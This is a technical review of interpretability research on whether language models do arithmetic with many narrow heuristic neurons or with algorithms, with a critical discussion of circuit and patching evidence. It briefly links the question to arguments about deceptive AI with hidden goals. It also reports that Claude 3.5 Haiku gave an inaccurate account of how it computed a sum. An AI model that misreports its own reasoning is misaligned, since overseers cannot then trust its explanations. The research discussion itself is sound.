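# Bags of heuristics in the arithmetic and reasoning of language models

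## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developers do not program it to do arithmetic, yet many such models complete "226 - 68 =" with "158". According to the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, the answer comes from a large number of narrow rules, each of which responds to one pattern in the two numbers and makes some answers a little more likely. No part of the model carries out subtraction, on this view. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues proposed this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) after examining four openly available models, with "226 - 68 =" as their running example. Other researchers have found something closer to a compact procedure in similar models. Part of the disagreement arises because papers use the same terms differently, so the terms need defining first.

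### Three ways to arrive at 158

The simplest possibility is that the model stored the answer. Memorisation in this strict sense means that the training text contained "226 - 68 = 158" and the model reproduces it, as a lookup table would. The table would need a million entries to cover every pair of numbers between 0 and 999, and a trillion to cover every pair with up to six digits. A model that relied only on such a table would also fail on every problem left out of its training. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, produced that failure in a control experiment by training a small transformer on random answers, so that it could learn only the individual cases. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the model got 87.8% of the training cases right, but its accuracy on unseen cases had not risen at all. Learning real addition and multiplication took far fewer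 passes, so they infer that the model had found some way of computing the answers. That seems right, but the result doesn't show how the model computed them, since a handful of partial rules would also beat learning by rote.

Strict memorisation is implausible for large numbers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) checked the test sums for an open model, Olmo-3, against the public data from its later training stages and found little exact overlap for sums of four and six digits. The much larger pretraining data could still contain some of them. However, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that models are more accurate on problems whose numbers occur more often in the pretraining data. Stored answers would explain this, but so would general rules that work better on familiar numbers.

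A second possibility is an algorithm, a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. An example is column subtraction with borrowing. In the units column, 6 minus 8 needs a borrow and leaves 8. The tens column needs another borrow and leaves 5, and the hundreds column leaves 1. A model that ran this procedure would do as well on new problems as on familiar ones, at least for numbers short enough for it to process.

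The third possibility is the bag of heuristics. A heuristic here is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and makes some answers more likely, without computing the answer alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three of them respond to "226 - 68 =":

- a rule for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which adds a point to every number in that range;
- a rule for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 8, which adds a point to every number ending in 8;
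- a rule for the remainders that the two numbers leave on division by 3, which adds a point to every number with remainder 2.

Only 158 gets three points. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, hence the word "bag". If the remainder rule does not respond, 158, 168 and 178 tie on two points each, and the model may give an answer that is off by exactly 10 or 20. A model that uses a bag of heuristics should therefore solve many unseen problems, because they contain familiar patterns, but fail on scattered others with answers that keep some features of the right one. One difficulty is that the first rule can respond to the size of the result only if something earlier in the model has supplied a rough estimate of the difference.

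These three possibilities differ in degree, from a rule that covers a single pair of numbers, which is a stored answer, to a rule that covers every pair, which is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues call their rules "memorized heuristics" and place the mechanism between memorisation and algorithm. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the three, because a large enough bag of heuristics could cover every problem with numbers up to 1,000, and a model that runs a real algorithm on noisy components will still make mistakes. Much of the evidence therefore comes from inside the network.

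### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, units that software splits the text into beforehand. Llama3-8B, the main model in Nikankin and colleagues' study, has one token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it receives "226 - 68 =" as four tokens, not as the separate digits that column subtraction requires. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which split numbers into single digits might give different results.

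Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. One run from the input to the next token is a forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a running internal state at each position, the residual stream, which begins as the token's vector and to which every component adds. Attention heads move information between positions. A head takes a weighted mixture of the states at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the state at the current position. This is how information about "226" and "68" reaches the "=" sign, where the model has to produce the answer.

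After attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), made up of units called neurons. With small constants left out, the block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_u g(x\cdot k_u)\,v_u .$$

Here *x* is the current internal state. Each neuron *u* has a fixed vector *k* that acts as a pattern detector. The product of *x* and *k* measures how well the state matches the pattern, and the function *g*, whose details vary between models, turns the match into an activation. The neuron then adds a second fixed vector, *v*, to the state in proportion to that activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced this reading and found that the patterns correspond to recognisable features of the training text, and that the vectors the neurons write favour tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories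 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual number of neurons in a layer as four times the length of the state vector, and even models with two to four billion parameters have hundreds of thousands of neurons in total.

The model compares the final state with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary to give each token a score (a logit). Because each component adds to the state, researchers can split the score for "158" into shares from each component. Apart from a final rescaling, a neuron's direct share is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output vector and the vector for "158". A neuron can "promote" an answer by adding to its score in this way.

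Each neuron in a transformer detects a pattern and writes a fixed vector, whatever the model computes, so finding pattern-detecting neurons does not rule out an algorithm. Distinguishing an algorithm from a bag of heuristics requires checking whether later neurons use the outputs of earlier ones as intermediate results, and whether the combined effect is correct across the whole domain.

### How researchers look inside

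*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting part of a network's activity on one input with the activity recorded on another. To test a component, Nikankin and colleagues run the model on "226 - 68 =" but give that component the activity it had on another, randomly chosen problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158, the correct answer, drops and that of 38, the answer to the other problem, rises, the component matters.

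Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal state to see whether they can read some quantity from it. The choice of quantity matters because the answer the model is about to give differs from the correct answer whenever the model is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) treats these two answers as separate quantities.

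A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Dalton could read the carries of an addition from Olmo-3's internal state. He then patched in activity from a matched problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. In 64 test pairs, the model never produced the complete answer that the changed carry required. Dalton acknowledges that he may have intervened in the wrong places, so the model may still use the carries, but the result is a good reason to distrust an argument that rests on probes alone.

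The components that carry out a task together form a circuit, and faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything else. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)},$$

where *NL* is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. They measure it for the circuit alone (*c*), for the model with every component ablated (∅) and for the intact model (*M*). A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than having nothing left. Because the measure uses scores, it is only a stand-in for accuracy: if a wrong answer edges ahead of the right one by a hair, *NL* stays close to 1 although the model's output is now wrong.

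Faithfulness also depends on the researcher's choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found systematically lower faithfulness scores for a well-known circuit for a grammatical task when the ablation used activity from other inputs instead of averages. The paper warns that a different method might have led to a different circuit, and so to a different account of the algorithm.

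A circuit can matter for a task but reveal little about how the model does that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for addition and five other tasks in five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with the other. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. At the median, only about 4% of the neurons in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples. This variation is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics, which would produce it because different sums contain different patterns, since it also appeared in tasks other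 than addition.

### Parallel, shallow and approximate are different things

Discussions of heuristics often conflate three contrasts. One is between parallel computation, where steps can happen at the same time, and serial computation, where one step needs the result of another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this contrast with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so adding solvers does not shorten the chain of steps, even if both puzzles take the same total work.

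Whether a computation is shallow or deep depends on the length of that chain. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it formally as the smallest depth of any circuit of simple operations that computes the same function. "Circuit" here has its computer science meaning of a wiring diagram, not a subset of a model's components. The definition has to limit the circuit's size, because a giant lookup table can compute any function at little depth. Memorisation is therefore the extreme case of reducing depth by adding width.

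Serial depth depends on whether later steps use the results of earlier ones, not on which layers they occupy. For example, a neuron in layer 17 and another in layer 30 may each add to the score of "158" without the later one using anything from the earlier one. Their contributions are then parallel, even though they come from different layers. "Shallow" can also mean superficial, as when a model responds to the wording of a problem and misses its structure. A rule can be superficial at any layer.

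A computation can be exact or approximate whether its steps run serially or in parallel. In column addition, each carry depends on the one to its right, but a carry-lookahead adder in computer hardware avoids most of the wait by working out in advance which groups of digits would pass a carry along. For two 16-digit binary numbers, it needs 8 rounds of elementary operations where the simple method needs 31, and it gives the same exact sum. An unordered set of independent results can also give an exact answer. For example, the difference 226 - 68 leaves remainder 4 on division by 7, 4 on division by 11 and 2 on division by 13. A machine can find each remainder from the remainders of the two operands, independently of the others, and 158 is the only number from 0 to 1,000 that fits all three. The same method works for every subtraction whose result falls in that range, so it counts as an algorithm,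 though it differs from a bag of heuristics only in that it never fails. A serial computation can also be approximate, as when a long simulation rounds its result at every step.

These contrasts are easy to merge. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe "shallow heuristics", for which they cite Nikankin and colleagues, as fast and close to memorisation, and "deeper algorithms" as slower and more general. That may be a fair description of some models, but evidence that a model adds up many pattern rules does not show that speed, depth and generality are related in this way.

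The question matters beyond arithmetic because some arguments about deceptive AI assume that training has a speed bias, meaning that it favours solutions that need less computation or fewer serial steps. This bias would count against a system that behaves well only to serve a hidden goal, because such a system has to work out that good behaviour serves the goal. If models do sums with bags of heuristics, that could be taken as a sign of a speed bias.

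## Single-neuron studies of arithmetic

The search for heuristics started with whole layers and narrowed to individual neurons. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied layers in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They asked four models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and used activation patching to find the components that produce the answer.

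### Where the answer appears

For a question with the answer *r*, the researchers patched in one component's activity from a question with the answer *s* and computed

$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(s)-P(s)}{P(s)}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right],$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the change. *E* is large if the component's new activity moves the model from *r* towards *s*. At the positions of the two numbers, the first MLP had a large effect. At the last position, where the model has to answer, the large effects came from attention in the middle layers and from MLPs in the middle and late layers.

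This suggested that attention carries the numbers to the last position and that the MLPs there compute the result. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should still have a large effect, but one that carries only the result should have almost none. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. In the other three models it fell from 33–44% to below 8%. The effect of attention hardly changed. This is good evidence for where the calculation happens, but it doesn't show how, since those MLPs could be using column addition or a bag of heuristics.

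Nikankin and colleagues tried to identify how language models do arithmetic in a study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, none of which were given extra training on arithmetic. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, keeping only prompts the model answered correctly.

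In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the circuit consists of all the MLPs and a few attention heads. Three heads serve all four operations. From the "=" sign, one attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20. The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication. When the researchers blocked the positions these three heads attend to from receiving anything from earlier tokens, the circuit worked as well as before. Each of the three heads therefore delivers information about a single token. Information about both 226 and 68 is first available at the "=" sign, about halfway through the network, which leaves the second half of the layers to combine them. A linear probe could read the correct answer with high accuracy only at that position, from layer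 16 on.

Nikankin and colleagues next patched the neurons in these later layers one at a time, and very few had much effect. The circuit remained highly faithful when they left only the 200 most important neurons in each layer (about 1.5%) active and fixed the rest at their averages. Across 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operation. On average, two operations share only 54% of the neurons that appear in either operation's set, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

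### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, they plotted its activation at the "=" sign for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the resulting maps showed bands, stripes or grids, which they sorted into five types:

- A range neuron responds when a number lies in an interval, such as a result between 240 and 270.
- A modulo neuron responds to a remainder. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 is active for results divisible by 8, and the tokens it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288.
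- A digit-pattern neuron responds to digits in certain places. One addition neuron in layer 31 is active for results with a 6 in the tens place and promotes 164, 163 and 464, among others.
- An identical-operands neuron responds when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron promotes 0.
- A multi-result neuron, which occurs only in division, promotes two to four unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

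A range, modulo or digit-pattern rule can apply to the first number, the second number or the result.

Nikankin and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what a neuron promotes, comparing its output vector directly with the vectors for the number tokens. Some neurons respond to a combination of both numbers and promote answers that fit it. The researchers call these direct heuristics. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers often promote no sensible answer. For example, a subtraction neuron in layer 16 responds to an 8 in the second number, but its top tokens are 369, 271 and 761. The researchers call this an indirect heuristic and think it supplies features for later layers to process.

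Indirect heuristics may not fit the description of an unordered bag. If a later neuron depends on an earlier neuron's output, the order matters, and the two form a short serial chain. The study did not trace which later neurons depend on which earlier ones, so the length of such chains is unknown.

An automatic rule assigned the labels. For a given label, let *H* be the set of prompts that fit it and *k* the size of that set. The rule finds the *k* prompts on which the neuron is most active, *T*, and computes

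$$\text{score}=\frac{|H\cap T|}{k}.$$

For direct heuristics, the rule first multiplies the neuron's activation by how much its output vector adds to the score of the correct answer. A neuron gets a heuristic's label if its match score for that heuristic is at least 0.6, and it can get several labels. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one heuristic.

The 91% figure needs some care, because a score of 0.6 is much harder to reach for some labels than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still score about 0.5 on the label "first number is even". On a label that fits one prompt in a hundred, an unrelated neuron would score about 0.01. There are also many labels to try, including 83 remainders for each number and 83 for the result. The researchers had no independent record of what the neurons do, so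 they chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand. The 91% shows that most of the important neurons have some recognisable regularity, but a weak tendency can be enough to match a broad label, so the label may describe only part of what the neuron does.

They also acknowledge that people invented the categories. They recognised no pattern in the maps of the other 9% of neurons, but those neurons could follow rules that nobody thought to look for.

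### How weak rules single out 158

Nikankin and colleagues documented three neurons in Llama3-8B that are active for the prompt "226 - 68 =". Two are in the first layer, where neurons add numerical features to each number. One of them is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and the other for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy the resulting representations to the "=" sign. In layer 24, neuron 12,439 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

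The layer-24 neuron alone can't distinguish 158 from the 30 other numbers in its range. An example can combine it with the earlier rule that favours numbers ending in 8 and, in place of the remainder rule, one that favours every number from 130 to 160. These two rules and the score of one point per rule are illustrative, but overlapping ranges are realistic because the study's range labels overlap too.

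| Candidate | 150 to 180 (documented) | Ends in 8 (illustrative) | 130 to 160 (illustrative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No other number gets three points, but a one-point lead is small. The model converts scores to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of 158 is only about 1.5% if the candidates are the numbers from 0 to 1,000. If each rule has five neurons, and each neuron adds one point, the probability rises to about 91%. A bag of weak rules can therefore give confident answers if enough neurons repeat or overlap one another.

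The last-digit rule depends on both the 6 in 226 and the 8 in 68, so a neuron that applies it must either respond to both digits or use a result that earlier neurons computed.

### Removing the neurons

If the heuristics produce the answers, removing one should mainly harm the problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first experiment removed one heuristic at a time. For a rule such as "first number is even", the researchers took 100 solved prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't, then set every neuron with that label to zero. Average accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95% to about 66%, a larger drop than on the other prompts. The researchers give two reasons why the model still got most of the fitting prompts right: a neuron often fails to respond to some of the prompts that its label covers, and several heuristics support each answer, so the others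 partly make up for the loss. Both reasons are plausible, but an algorithm with duplicated parts would also keep working after some of them were removed.

In the second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove for each prompt. They listed the heuristics that fit the prompt's two numbers and correct result, then removed the neurons that matched those heuristics best. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons labeled with heuristics that did not fit the prompt. This happened in all four models, and Llama3-70B's results were closest to those of Llama3-8B.

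The result of this experiment is unsurprising. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, and the matching rule for direct heuristics already accounts for how much a neuron promotes that answer. Removing neurons that promote 158 should make 158 less likely, whatever calculation activated them. Many of the comparison neurons were probably barely active on the prompt, so setting them to zero would change little. The experiment confirms that the labels help predict which neurons matter for which problem, but it can't show whether those neurons are independent rules or the output stage of an algorithm.

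The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong, to test two explanations for the mistakes. The first was that too few heuristics applied, but the failed problems had more matching neurons on average than the solved ones. The second was that the heuristics applied but promoted the right answer too weakly. On average, they did promote it more weakly in the failed problems, but the difference was slight.

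That is weak evidence for the bag of heuristics. The sample is small, and the comparison covers only the correct answer's score. The model makes a mistake when another number scores higher. In the worked example, 158 could get its usual three points and still lose if unrelated neurons gave 168 two extra points. A better test would measure the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, and check whether that wrong answer fits most of the active rules.

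### How the heuristics develop in training

To test whether a model first learns some other method and adopts the heuristics later, Nikankin and colleagues examined publicly released checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They looked at every 10,000th step from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. Across checkpoints, the neurons that kept the same role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the total effect of all heuristic neurons present at the time. Removing 25 well-matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is "unlikely".

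The gradual build-up is decent evidence against a sudden change of method after step 23,000. It can't rule out an earlier change, and the removal test has the same weakness here as before. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic. At the end of training, it got 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and only 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0, because the study discards remainders and the first number is often the smaller one. A model that fails 96% of subtractions has no reliable algorithm for them, but this is weak evidence about Llama3-8B, which gets 96% of them right.

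Using only problems the model solved makes this worse for the weaker models. GPT-J gets 9% of subtractions right, so its subtraction circuit is based on a small and possibly unusual set of problems. The selection matters less for Llama3-8B, whose lowest accuracy is 84%, on multiplication.

### The same neurons in words and code

Stolfo and colleagues had already found some evidence that GPT-J's arithmetic does not rely only on rules tied to the surface of the text, such as one that might recognise "8" but not "eight". They ranked the 4,096 components of one late MLP's output vector by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 were the same for sums in digits and sums in words. The overlap was 22% to 23% between arithmetic and a task that only required finding a number in the text, and about 10% between arithmetic and factual questions, which is what chance would produce.

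Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, extended the comparison to the neurons that match heuristics. They gave Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. Format made a large difference to accuracy. Llama3-8B solved 96.9% of the multiplications in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. For each format, they found the 200 most important neurons in each late layer, then looked for neurons common to all three lists. In Llama3-8B, the three lists shared between 733 and 803 neurons, depending on the operation.

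When Naganna and colleagues fixed all other late MLP neurons at their average values, the shared neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the set was large enough. Removing the shared neurons made performance fall rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. But the experiment left attention and the layers before layer 16 intact, so the model could still process the word problem, identify the operation and bring the numbers to the last position as usual. The shared neurons are therefore sufficient only for the late stage of the calculation.

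The researchers also tested problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. For example, they recorded the shared neurons' activity while the model solved a sum in Python, then inserted it while the model was failing on the same sum in symbols. Inserting the activity of about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The rate was 80% to 85% for multiplication. For division, it was about 90% when the activity came from word problems but varied more when it came from code. Inserting the activity of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

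Naganna and colleagues infer from this that failures come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. That's fair for the late neurons. But these neurons write an answer that the successful run had already worked out, so the transplant may have just delivered the finished answer. Replacing the faulty activity doesn't reveal what caused it, and the fault could still lie in the earlier layers or in attention, where the three formats might well use different circuits.

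The study also applied the matching rule of Nikankin and colleagues to the shared neurons, once for each format. On average over the four operations, only 30.6% of these neurons got exactly the same types of label in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. These rates are far above chance, since shuffled labels agreed exactly in about 5% of cases or fewer, and most neurons had labels that overlapped between formats. Still, if a neuron had one fixed rule and the method identified it, its label should rarely change with the format. Either many neurons do somewhat different things in different formats, or the labels are too crude to capture what stays the same.

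### Whether an algorithm could produce the same neurons

Suppose an engineer built an exact subtraction algorithm into the layers of a transformer. After computing the last digit of the result, the algorithm might encode that digit in ten neurons, one for each possible value. The neuron for 8 would be active for every result ending in 8 and would promote all such numbers. Other neurons would encode the tens and hundreds digits. The matching rule would label all of these neurons as digit-pattern heuristics. Removing the neuron for 8 would harm only problems with answers ending in 8, and removing all the neurons that fit a given problem would make the answer wrong. Both removal experiments would therefore give the same kind of result as they did in Llama3-8B, even though this transformer uses an exact algorithm.

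Many of the real neurons could have this role, because their labels concern the result. In Naganna and colleagues' data on symbolic addition in Llama3-8B, labels for a property of the result are more than four times as common as labels for a property of just one number. These neurons also appear in late layers. The study's probe could identify the correct answer in over half of test cases from layer 19 on, while the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24 and the one for multiples of 8 is in layer 29. Both may respond to an answer that is already largely complete. A probe can't prove that they do, but because it is possible, showing that a neuron detects a pattern isn't enough to show that it applies an independent rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, interpret late neurons in GPT-J as reading a sum that earlier layers computed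 with the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles.

Changes in accuracy do not show what each neuron contributes to the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, learned more by checking which digit of the answer changed. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguished calculations in one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, from other calculations in that position. Then they copied those neurons' activity from one sum to another. The model normally completes 347 + 231 with 578. When given the units neurons' activity from 261 + 512, which makes 773, it answered 573, changing only the last digit.

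Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. The groups are selective, but transplants gave only partial control over the answer. In Llama3-8B, the transplant produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups are also large. On average, each one in Llama3-8B includes about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments left out every problem with a carry or a borrow, such as 226 - 68, which needs two borrows, so the digits were independent by design. A supplementary experiment on Llama3-8B did find the same mechanisms in additions with carries.

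The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that promotes results ending in 8 can count both as a digit-pattern heuristic and as a member of a units group. Deciding whether a model uses an algorithm would require knowing whether such neurons cover all ten digits and whether they respond correctly to every pair of numbers that produces each digit.

Nikankin and colleagues also mention a simpler case that raises the question of coverage, a small transformer called Othello-GPT. It was trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of opposing pieces, and learned to predict legal moves. Researchers who analysed the model found many rules tied to particular squares. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to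 the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. In the later layers, hundreds of neurons each recognise, almost without error, arrangements that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

Even there, a list of local rules does not settle whether the model has an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks each square in turn with the same few lines of code. A transformer has to run these checks in parallel, with separate neurons for separate squares, so the same program would look like a collection of unrelated local rules. It would be reasonable to call the collection an algorithm if a short description generated all the rules. If some squares lacked rules, or the rules differed between squares for no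 reason in the game, it would be a bag of heuristics.

By this standard, arithmetic neurons look more like a bag of heuristics than the engineer's machine. They miss many prompts that their labels cover, and some are oddly specialized, such as a multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, which a method based on decimal digits would not need. Redundancy and noise might explain some of this, and Nikankin and colleagues did not check whether their neurons fit a regular scheme.

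The choice of problems limits the test further. With both numbers between 0 and 300, there are 90,601 possible additions, few enough for a large set of partial rules to cover almost all. Each number and each answer was a single token, so the model never had to carry a digit from one output token to the next. Testing longer numbers would better distinguish the two explanations, because an algorithm could reuse the same steps for additional digits, while rules for results between 150 and 180 would help little.

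## Studies of internal number representations

A list of neurons does not explain how their outputs combine into an answer. Other researchers have therefore traced the internal representations of numbers from the input to the "=" sign. Two studies from early 2025 did this for sums of numbers below 100. One model combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Three others represent numbers as points on circles and seem to add them by adding angles. The sum 36 + 59 = 95, which needs a carry because 6 + 9 is 15, allows a direct comparison of the two accounts.

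### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Because individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made up of 30 million units they call features. A feature works much like a neuron, but it is trained to be inactive on most inputs, so it tends to have a meaning people can recognise.

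For a given prompt, the researchers work out which features influence the answer, group similar ones by hand and draw a graph of the influences between the groups. The graph describes the substitute model, so they then change the corresponding activity in the real model and check whether the effects match. To label the arithmetic features, they plot each one's activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

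In the graph for 36 + 59, two main paths run side by side:

- The rough path starts with features for the approximate size of the numbers, such as one for adding something near 57. These feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path starts with features for the exact last digits. These feed a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

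The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. The rough path's estimate therefore only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum for the last digit to determine the answer. The model also needs no separate step for the carry, because the rough path estimates the whole sum, so its estimate is already in the nineties rather than the eighties.

Lookup features, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", map a pair of input properties to a property of the output. A single neuron that adds a contribution from each of two digits and responds when the total passes a threshold can't detect only the pairs that sum to 5. Suppose it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold, and the neuron also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. Two layers solve the problem because the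 first can detect particular pairs of digits and the second can combine the pairs with the same result.

The last-digit path is therefore a short serial chain of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues did not trace, although it runs in parallel with the other path.

The team tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Doing this to the features for the final 6 of 36 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The particular wrong digit therefore probably means little, and the separation of the two paths is the more reliable result.

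Whether this is an algorithm depends on how many additions it covers. A system can always give the right answer if it has the exact last digit of a sum and an estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5. Finding the last digit requires a table of 100 ordered pairs of digits, and Lindsey and colleagues say that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. They also found that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from a 7 + 8 lookup as well as from the 6 + 9 lookup. The path that estimates the sum is harder to assess, because a graph for one prompt doesn't show how large the error is on others.

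### One lookup feature in many settings

The 6 + 9 feature is also active in texts that don't state a sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and so ends at minute 45. It is also active in a financial table whose costs rise by a regular amount.

The running example, 36 + 59, also arises when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five features from the graphs for plain sums and features for when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 lookup features with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

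The feature handles only one pair of last digits, but it does so in tables, citations and equations alike, which a rule tied to the wording of an arithmetic problem could not do. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how the model recognises that a citation requires addition, which may be the harder part of the task.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. It completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the wrong answer, 9, but also feed features that multiply 9 by 3. Features that respond to the type of expression favour the second use. If the graph is right, the model adds and then multiplies in one forward pass, which an unordered set of votes on the final answer could not do. The researchers call the graph suggestive of a general strategy, and a single small example doesn't support more than that.

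Claude 3.5 Haiku described a different method when asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced its answer in this conversation too and found the same kinds of features as in the plain sum. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9, but no step in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses heuristics or the school algorithm.

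### What the substitute can miss

The graphs have several weaknesses. The substitute copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph doesn't show why a head attends to one token and not another. It also reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, with an error of about 22% in the team's largest version for this model. Each graph includes the missing part as unexplained input. Even when the substitute gives the right output, it may compute it differently from the original model. When the team compared the effects of changes in the two models, the effects agreed fairly well one layer later but differed more over further layers.

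Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They acknowledge that this selection is biased and describe the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist.

The substitute's form creates a further problem for arithmetic, because it consists of separate features, each active on a small share of inputs. If the real model represented the last digit as a position on a circle, the substitute would probably cut the circle into arcs and assign some features to each. The researchers acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. The method is good at finding what influences what, but it could make a continuous representation look like a table.

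### Numbers on a helix

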